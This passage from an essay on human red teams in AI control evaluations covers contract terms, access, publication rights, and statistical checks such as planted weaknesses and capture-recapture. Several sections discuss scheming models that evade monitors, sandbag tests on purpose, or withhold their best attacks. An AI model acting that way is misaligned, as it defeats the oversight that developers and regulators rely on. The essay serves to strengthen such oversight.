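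Such large bonuses can still be good value. The developer pays the $2 million only if the team succeeds, so with a 2% chance of success the expected cost is $40,000, the same as paying for the week directly. If finding the flaw before deployment saves the developer $500 million, the week is worth $10 million on average.

But a badly designed bonus can send the team after the wrong attacks. Suppose each accepted attack earns $50,000. In three weeks the team could find six minor variants of a known trick and collect $300,000. Or it could spend that time on a difficult idea with a 30% chance of defeating the whole protocol, which would earn $15,000 on average. The difficult idea would pay better on average only if the bonus for it were more than $1 million.

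One remedy is to pay for any increase in the best attack success rate. At $50,000 per percentage point, raising the best rate from 2% to 10% earns $400,000, and a later variant that also works 10% of the time earns nothing. The team gains nothing by revealing improvements one at a time, since going from 2% to 6% and then to 10% earns the same total. This formula would undervalue an attack that works only 6% of the time but exploits a different weakness. The team should earn something for that attack too, because fixing the weakness behind the stronger attack would leave the other one in place.

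Bonuses cause other problems that a formula can't fix:

- The team may favour attacks that are easy to demonstrate over slow sabotage that is hard to test.
- It may save an attack for the next contract if it expects a bigger bonus then.
- An engineer on the blue team could leave a gap open, tell an attacker about it and share the money.
- If the developer both judges the attacks and pays the bonuses, it saves money each time it rejects one.
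- A team that earns nothing from a sound protocol will prefer to work on weak ones.

A base fee that covers the full cost of the work deals with the last of these problems. Addressing the others requires a judge with no financial stake and records of who told the attackers what.

Bonuses also seem to break the open letter's rule against payments that depend on findings. The signatories presumably worried most about evaluators who earn more for reassuring results, but their wording also covers payments for alarming ones. That makes sense, because an evaluator that earns more from alarming results isn't a neutral source on how safe a protocol is.

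The two aims are compatible if one organisation builds the attacks and another estimates the overall risk. The contractors building attacks could earn a bonus for each one that works, while the evaluator gets a fixed fee. The developer or pool would have to pay for both, but readers would know that the evaluator's fee didn't depend on its conclusion.

### What the team may see

Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's list of what they may now receive, quoted by ITPro, includes intermediate model versions, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Each evaluator gets the access that it and OpenAI agree its task requires, and the tasks are quite narrow.

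| Evaluator | Task | Known length | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which training rewards good results? | Not stated | One training run |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Six weeks | No public results about models in internal use only |
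| Goodfire | What goes on inside models during training? | Not stated | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's project comes to about 100 person-weeks, compared with six for the visit by METR and Redwood Research that summer. This is a big improvement, although Apollo has to use some of that time to examine training and past use as well as look for attacks.

METR's other planned project, a second and broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, matters most for control evaluations. OpenAI has agreed to it in principle, but the two sides hadn't settled its scope when OpenAI announced the programme. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's study of the training run was narrower than METR had proposed.

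Critics said all this fell well short of the September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that "nobody has access to internal Slack," where staff message each other. thezvi welcomed the agreements and called the evaluators good picks, but pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

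OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because an evaluator can have deep access to one training run and still see far less of the company than an employee does.

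Apollo agrees that access is too narrow in places. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, it believes a truly independent evaluation requires the same access as an employee, including all useful data and records, even those the developer would rather hide. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, for now, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

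That promise is hard to enforce. An inconvenient document will often contain trade secrets too, and Apollo can't assess the reason for withholding a document it doesn't know exists. A red team could ask for a list of everything the developer has withheld, with a reason for each item. The list would take time to prepare and might reveal sensitive information, but the team could at least see which parts of the protocol it hadn't tested.

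Control evaluations allow a simpler rule than "employee-like access". The red team could have every permission that the developer gives its most privileged AI agent, plus the documents the team needs to understand the protocol. For example, the team could read the company's internal messages if the agent can. If a developer considers a system too sensitive for two vetted visitors, it should explain why it lets a model use that system when it can't rule out that the model is scheming.

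### Whom it may question

The engineers who work there usually know things that written records may leave out, such as that everyone ignores a certain alarm or that a server never got the new monitor. A red team that talks to them can spend its time on promising weaknesses instead of searching blindly. Von Arx said such interviews "help you find your blind spots."

Under the November terms, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may question, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI into the conversation before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI said evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

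Suppose three of 40 engineers know about a serious gap, and the developer puts forward five engineers without trying to hide anything. The chance that the five include someone who knows is only about 34%. If all 40 could approach the red team in confidence, and each of the three had a 50% chance of doing so, the team would hear about the gap 88% of the time. If fear cut each engineer's chance to 10%, that would fall to 27%.

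In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Whatever the truth about the dismissals, they gave OpenAI's staff a reason to be afraid. Balesni is the lead author on the 2024 outline of control evaluations. Korbak gave the 2025 talk on the UK institute's version and was OpenAI's technical contact for the METR and Redwood team that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

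Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Korbak wrote that the only reason the company gave him was how he had communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and had been unable to get it removed.

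OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. It told KJZZ (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*) that all three fired employees had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also said that it remained committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the recommendations the three had made in a letter to its safety leadership. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

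Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the evidence is private. But the dismissals could discourage contact with evaluators in either case. Employees have learned that they could be fired for a mistake in what they share with an evaluator, if OpenAI is right, or even for careful contact, if the researchers are right. CNBC reported that Balesni wrote in his posts that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

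A developer can reduce this fear by listing in writing what any employee may tell the red team, and by having someone outside the employee's chain of command review any punishment related to talking to the team. Staff also need a private way to reach the team. These measures give the developer less control over its secrets, and an employee with a grudge may mislead the team.

OpenAI has a reasonable rule for keeping rumours out of Apollo's reports. Apollo can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule should restrict a red team less than most evaluators, because the team can often test a tip by attacking. If an engineer mentions an unmonitored server and the attack on it works, the team can report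 the result without quoting the engineer. The limits on who may speak to the team do more damage, because they can prevent the team from hearing the tip at all.

### Who judges success

OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluations recommends testing safeguards with a set-up "designed to elicit the strongest credible attack", so someone has to decide which attacks are credible. Anthropic told Reuters that the evaluators it has worked with before control their own criteria and conclusions, so those evaluators would presumably decide this themselves.

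If the red team judges its own attacks, the developer can't dismiss a good one, but the team has an incentive to rule its attacks valid, especially if it earns a bonus for success. If the developer judges, it has the opposite incentive, to call awkward attacks unrealistic. A separate judge avoids both conflicts, but one more outsider then needs access to the protocol and pay for the time it takes to understand it.

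The contract should specify who appoints the judge and set a deadline for the judge's decision. Without a deadline, a developer can keep an attack from counting until after the launch by disputing it. If an attack counts as successful unless the judge rejects it within ten working days, the developer has a reason to argue its case quickly. However, the developer may then have to delay a launch over an attack that the judge would have rejected with more time.

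If no separate judge is available, the red team and the developer can each publish their own count of successful attacks. If the red team counts 8% of attacks as successful and the developer counts 2%, readers will know that the result depends on the disputed attacks.

### Who controls publication

In September Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October.

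Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text and its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

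Earlier in the year OpenAI had insisted on more control than that.

| Work | What the developer could do | What evaluators could say about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post | Not stated |
| METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring, summer 2026 | OpenAI could redact sensitive information | They could not independently disclose redactions |
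| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| New evaluators at Anthropic, as of October 2026 | Anthropic may comment on and approve reports | Not settled |

METR (2026) disclosed the approval requirement at the top of its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers could take it into account. Channel NewsAsia reported the summer exercise's ban on disclosing redactions. Apollo's terms are clearly better than either.

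Faculty may have the weakest position of any embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays it, does other business with its parent company and, if Faculty counts as a new firm, can refuse to approve its reports. Anthropic says it will keep this approval right only while evaluators learn how its models work. A contract could make that credible by setting an end date.

A developer with the right to block reports can mislead readers even if it never changes a word. Suppose 30 of every 100 reports contain a serious finding, and the developer blocks half of those. Readers then see 85 reports, of which 15, or about 18%, contain a serious finding, so the developer looks safer than it is.

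Developers need some control over what the red team publishes, because a detailed attack could help criminals or end up in a model's training data. But what a company regards as a trade secret can also be important evidence of risk. A contract could let the developer remove technical details but guarantee that the evaluator can publish its overall conclusion, the attack success rate and a note on anything removed, so the developer couldn't keep a bad score to itself. If the two sides disagree about a redaction, a regulator or an independent member of the developer's board could read the full text and decide.

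A company can influence a report by limiting investigators' time and access, even if they are free to publish what they find, as the investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows. METR and Redwood evidently had some freedom, since they published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. But OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and at first offered only two days on site, later extended to six. The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a person's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones.

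If a developer grants a red team full editorial independence but allows only six days for the attacks, the team can write whatever it likes but will have had too little time to find much. The contract should therefore guarantee time on site as well as the right to publish.

### Who can end the work

A developer that can stop the work at any time has power over every other term of the agreement. It can end an exercise that is going badly or decline to renew. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that developers could suspend the accounts of researchers testing their models, and that few offered a proper appeal. An embedded team with a contract has more protection than those researchers. But OpenAI's agreements are short pilots, and further work with METR and Transluce depends on new agreements.

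Early termination is especially dangerous under the stopping rule that Balesni and colleagues outlined, because a team that has lost its access can't make more proposals, and a careless reader could mistake the cancelled test for a pass. The contract should state that a cancelled test gives no result and that the developer can't cite it as evidence of safety.

The developer still needs a way to stop an attack that threatens real systems. The contract could let it pause the work immediately for a few days, and for longer only if the judge agrees that the danger is real. If the developer ends the work early for any other reason, the contract could require it to pay the full fee and let the team announce that the work ended and publish what it had found. The developer would then risk paying for work it no longer wants, for example if it drops the model halfway through.

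A red team that resigns should have to publish a short reason for leaving. If it resigned because the developer blocked its access, readers need to know that, but a team that hopes for future contracts may prefer to say nothing. The duty to publish would also protect the team, which could tell the developer that it was required to give the reason.

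## Checking whether the red team was strong enough

A red team can have fair pay, full access and the right to publish, and still be bad at finding attacks. Nobody knows how to prove that a team is as good at this as a scheming model. But a regulator can catch many weak teams by having someone plant weaknesses for them to find, giving a second team the same task, checking when the discoveries were made, and holding the developer to rules it set before the test.

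### Planting weaknesses

One way to test a red team is for someone outside it to plant, say, ten weaknesses in a copy of the protocol and count how many the team finds. If the team finds only three, its failure to find other weaknesses is poor evidence that the protocol has none.

The idea of planting flaws comes from software testing. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) traces it to Mills, who proposed adding artificial defects to a program before testing it. Dividing the number of real defects the tester finds by the share of planted defects found gives an estimate of how many real ones exist. If a red team finds six of ten planted weaknesses and nine real ones, its detection rate is 60%. The estimated number of real weaknesses is then 9 / 0.6, or 15, which leaves about six undiscovered.

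This works only if the planted weaknesses are as hard to find as the real ones. Briand and colleagues cite an objection from Musa, who argued that planted defects are much easier to find. If a protocol has 20 real weaknesses and a team finds 80% of the planted weaknesses but only 40% of the real ones, it will find eight real ones, and the formula will estimate a total of ten.

A developer can make the test more realistic by putting back faults it has since repaired. Anthropic and OpenAI both have private reports from outside red teams that describe real faults in their monitoring. But because someone has already found these faults, they may be easier to find than the ones still undiscovered.

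Planting more weaknesses also makes a weak team less likely to pass by luck. A team that finds only half of such weaknesses has a one in eight chance of finding three out of three, but only about a 5% chance of finding eight or more out of ten. The team shouldn't know how many there are, or it may stop looking once it has found them all. The weaknesses have to be planted in an isolated copy of the protocol, because a real agent could exploit them in the live one.

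A high score shows that the team can find the kinds of weakness the planter thought of. If the planter and the team share a blind spot, the planter won't plant a weakness there.

### Giving a second team the same task

Two red teams attack the same protocol without talking to each other. One finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. So the second team found half of the 12 weaknesses on the first team's list. If it also found half of all the weaknesses in the protocol, its ten are half of the total:

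estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams know of 16 weaknesses (12 + 10 − 6), which leaves about four that neither has found.

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, releasing them, and seeing what share of the next catch is marked. Researchers first applied this method, called capture-recapture, to software inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004). In an inspection, people read a program or its design to find mistakes.

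The formula still works if one team is better than the other, but it is very sensitive to the overlap, as the same two lists show.

| Weaknesses on both lists | Estimated total | Known | Estimated number still unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| 5 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 6 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 7 | 17 | 15 | 2 |

Somebody has to decide whether two attacks exploit the same weakness or two similar ones. Changing that decision for a single pair of attacks can nearly double the estimated number of weaknesses still unfound, so the person who decides should have no stake in the estimate.

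Both teams also need to attack the same version of the protocol. If the blue team fixes flaws after the first team leaves, the second team can't find those flaws. And if a manager saves effort by sending the teams to different systems, their findings will overlap little and the estimate will be far too high.

### Why similar teams make the estimate too low

A larger overlap lowers the estimate, and teams can overlap because they think alike. If the example also included 15 weaknesses of a kind that neither team would consider, the teams would still find 12 and 10, with six in common, and the formula would still give 20. The true total would be 35, so 19 weaknesses would remain unfound instead of four.

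Even without a complete blind spot, the estimate will be too low if some weaknesses are much harder to find than others. Suppose each team has an 80% chance of finding each of a protocol's ten easy weaknesses and a 10% chance of finding each of its 40 hard ones. On average, each team finds 12 (eight easy and four hard), and about seven are on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 21, when there are 50.

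Software researchers have found this bias in practice. Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on requirements documents, which describe what a program must do. Software professionals at a NASA centre had inspected the documents, and the researchers compared each estimate with a separate count of the defects. The estimates tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors, when no version was accurate enough. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also reported that the method underestimates the remaining faults, because software work doesn't fully meet its assumptions. They improved the estimates with a correction based on experience. Control evaluations have little experience to base such a correction on, since almost nobody has learned afterwards how many weaknesses a protocol had.

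Another possible remedy is to measure the correlation between inspectors instead of assuming they are independent, as *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture-recapture model* (2006) proposes. But two teams don't provide enough information to estimate that correlation. They produce only three numbers (found by the first only, by the second only and by both), and the formula already needs all three to work out each team's detection rate and the total.

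Four teams would be better, but few developers could find that many. An easier option is to have four members of one red team search alone for the first week and hand in their lists before comparing notes. The team loses a week of collaboration, and its members may think even more alike than two separate teams would.

A rough estimate can be good enough for deciding whether to keep looking. El Emam and Laitenberger studied inspections with exactly two inspectors and concluded that the best estimator for that case led to better decisions than never inspecting again. This suggests that in a control evaluation, a high two-team estimate of unfound weaknesses is a good reason to continue the search. A low estimate is a poor reason to stop, because the estimate tends to be too low.

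The estimate also counts every weakness equally, but a protocol's score depends on the best attack. Four unfound weaknesses might all be trivial, or one of them might let an attack succeed half the time. A reader should compare the teams' best attacks as well as their lists. If the first team's best attack works 2% of the time and the second team's works 15% of the time, the first team badly understated the risk, even if the lists agree closely.

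### Recording when the discoveries came

Keeping a dated log of discoveries takes almost no effort, and the log can reveal differences between teams whose final reports look identical. For example, two teams might each find 14 weaknesses in three weeks. One finds eight in the first week, four in the second and two in the third. If the number keeps halving, that team will find only about two more, however long it continues. The other finds four, then five, then five, so it shows no sign of running out when it stops.

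Software researchers use similar records. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) describes fitting curves to inspection data to predict the total number of defects. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) uses capture-recapture to predict the total number of bugs as batches of reports come in from many outside testers.

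The red team's log should include the hours spent on attacks each week, since a team that spends its last week writing the report will find few new attacks that week. It should also show when the best attack improved. If the best success rate rose from 2% to 9% two days before the deadline, 9% is probably not the highest rate the team could have reached.

A team can also write down how many weaknesses it thinks it missed. After three weeks at Anthropic, David Rein of METR suspected that roughly five to 20 basic vulnerabilities remained in the company's monitoring system. He had devised one of his most reliable attacks with almost no trial and error, which also suggests the search was far from complete. His range was a personal judgement, but a developer can test such estimates by asking a team for its guess before a second team starts work, then comparing the guess with what the second team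 finds.

When a red team stops finding new attacks, its current members have run out of ideas they can carry out with their tools and permissions. A new member with a different background might find more within a day.

### Setting the rules before the results

A developer that can end the search whenever it likes may end it after one quiet week, meaning a week in which the team finds no serious new attack. If a team has the same 30% chance every week of finding one, 70% of first weeks will be quiet even though the team is far from finished. Requiring three quiet weeks in a row makes it less likely that the search ends early by luck. The same team would then have a 34% chance of stopping after the first three weeks, and would work for a little over six weeks on average.

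The developer should also decide in advance what it will do with each result. It might commit to the following before the first attack:

- If the best attack works at least 1% of the time, the developer changes the protocol and a new team tests it.
- If the red team finds fewer than seven of ten planted weaknesses, its result doesn't count and a stronger team starts again.
- If serious new weaknesses are still appearing at the deadline, the team gets more time and the launch waits.

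*Red vs Blue, but for Evals*, a forum post about testing models that may try to deceive their testers, proposes a similar commitment. The test's designers would register beforehand how the results will determine their decisions, including which safeguards they will use. They would also declare what they assume the model can do, and a referee could veto any strategy that goes beyond those assumed capabilities.

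The rules should also cover repairs. Balesni and colleagues suggest limiting what the blue team learns about successful attacks, to give it a reason to build safeguards that work against attacks it hasn't seen. A red team with 12 successful attacks could describe eight and withhold four. If the repaired protocol stops the eight but not the four, the blue team has probably blocked individual attacks without fixing the weaknesses behind them. The developer can't use the protocol while the red team is withholding attacks, because its engineers would be running a system without being told about its known holes.

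Commitments like these make a developer more predictable without making its rules good. A rule that ends the search after 40 hours is still bad even if the developer wrote it down in advance. The developer can also easily drop the rule without telling anyone, so an outsider should hold a dated copy.

### When the model may be better than the people

All of these checks measure the red team against human ability. People choose the planted weaknesses and staff the second team, and when new entries stop appearing in the log, it means that people have run out of ideas. A red team could do well on every check and still miss an attack that a more capable model would find.

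Comparing people directly with the model is more useful. During the exercise at Anthropic, Rein tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could devise working attacks on the company's monitors. Unlike strong human red-teamers, the model needed repeated attempts, hints and full details of the monitor's instructions, and it often made severe mistakes even when he gave it an effective strategy. This is decent evidence that people could stand in for that model in early March 2026, but it doesn't apply to later models.

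Another problem with the comparison is that a scheming model would gain from looking like a bad attacker. *Red vs Blue, but for Evals* explains why deliberate poor performance gets harder to rule out as models improve. A model that only receives instructions can recognise the test and perform badly on purpose. If the testers reward it for success during training, it can avoid ever showing the skill, so there is nothing to reward. Training it to copy worked examples is much harder to resist, but people usually have to write the examples, and copying them won't normally reveal skills beyond the writers' own. This method therefore stops working at about the point where the model becomes more skilled than the red team.

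The post allows an exception for tasks where the right answer comes from running a process instead of asking a person. Judging attack ideas could be such a task. Testers could try hundreds of ideas against a monitor, record which ones work, and train the model to predict the results. If it then predicted new results better than the red team did, the developer would know the model was the better judge of attacks. But the exception covers only tasks like sorting or scoring, so testers couldn't use this method to find out whether the model could write a better attack from scratch.

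Adding AI models to the red team may help, since a strong model could suggest attacks that no person would think of. A commenter on the post argues that the red team has to be as capable as the untrusted model, which probably means using that same model when AI progress is very fast. If that model were scheming, it could hold back its best attacks.

A developer could also compare teams of different skill. If average security engineers succeed 1% of the time, good specialists 2% and the best available attackers 2.2%, extra skill seems to add little. If the figures are 1%, 6% and 20%, a more skilled attacker would probably succeed even more often, so the developer shouldn't treat 20% as an upper limit. Even the first set of results covers only the kinds of attack that people can think of.

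Evaluators who use a human red team should state which models the evaluation covers and give evidence that the team was better than those models at devising attacks. Once a new model does as well as the team in a fair comparison, the old result no longer gives an upper bound on the risk from that model.

### What a report should disclose

Readers who can't run any of these checks can still ask what the red team did. They can learn most of what they need from seven facts.

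| What to disclose | What a reader could get wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Hours spent attacking | "Three weeks" could mean 60 hours of work or 600. |
| People, their backgrounds and who chose them | The team may have had no experience of attacking AI systems. |
| Access that the team asked for and didn't get | The score may leave out the weakest system. |
| Attempts, including failures, with the number of distinct ideas and the trials of each | Thousands of trials may all have tested one poor idea. |
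| Changes to the protocol during testing | Different attacks may have faced different protocols. |
| Redactions, with the subject of each | The developer may have removed the worst finding. |
| Fixes that nobody outside the developer has checked | The repairs may not work. |

Most of these facts are of no use to a thief or a scheming model. A developer can reveal that a team tried 40 ideas without describing any of them, and it can say in general terms which system the team couldn't enter.

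Evaluators already publish some of the conditions and limits of their work, as Rein and Kaufman did after testing OpenAI's monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain them publicly "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot. A red team needs this right in its contract before it starts, since a developer with a disappointing result has little reason to grant it afterwards.

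A developer can inflate some of these figures. A team can add hours by running an old attack overnight, or count small variations as separate ideas. The judge should therefore confirm the number of distinct ideas, and an outsider should be able to compare the totals with the log.

### Applying the list to a safety claim

Imagine that a developer publishes this claim:

"An independent red team spent four weeks attacking the safeguards on our internal AI agents, and only 0.4% of its attempts succeeded. We have fixed every weakness it found."

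Both sentences could be true and still leave a reader with several false beliefs.

| What a reader might conclude | How it could be false | Missing disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| The best attack works 0.4% of the time. | The team tried ten attacks 50 times each, and the only two successes came from the same attack, which therefore worked 4% of the time. | Attempts |
| The search was thorough. | One person worked on it for ten hours a week. | Hours and people |
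| The team tested all the safeguards. | The developer kept it out of the system that controls the agents' permissions. | Access refused |
| The 0.4% describes the protocol now in use. | The developer rewrote the monitor halfway through the test and again afterwards. | Changes to the protocol |
| The fixes work. | They block the exact attacks that the team used, and small variations still succeed. | Unverified fixes |
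| The team found nothing worse. | The developer removed a finding from the team's report as a trade secret. | Redactions |

The claim also supports no conclusion about how many weaknesses remain, because it mentions no planted weaknesses, second team or log. And it gives no reason to think the team was better at devising attacks than the agents it represented.

With the missing facts, the same developer's claim might read as follows:

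"Three people, chosen by an outside evaluator, spent 400 hours attacking our safeguards. We refused them access to the permissions system. They tried ten distinct attacks 50 times each, and the best succeeded twice. They found six of ten planted weaknesses and were still finding new ones in the final week. We changed the monitor once during the test and removed two passages from their report, both about the monitor's code. Nobody outside the company has checked our repairs."

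This version is much less reassuring, but a regulator could act on it. The regulator could ask for a longer search by a stronger team, insist on a test of the permissions system, and have someone attack the repairs before the developer relies on them.
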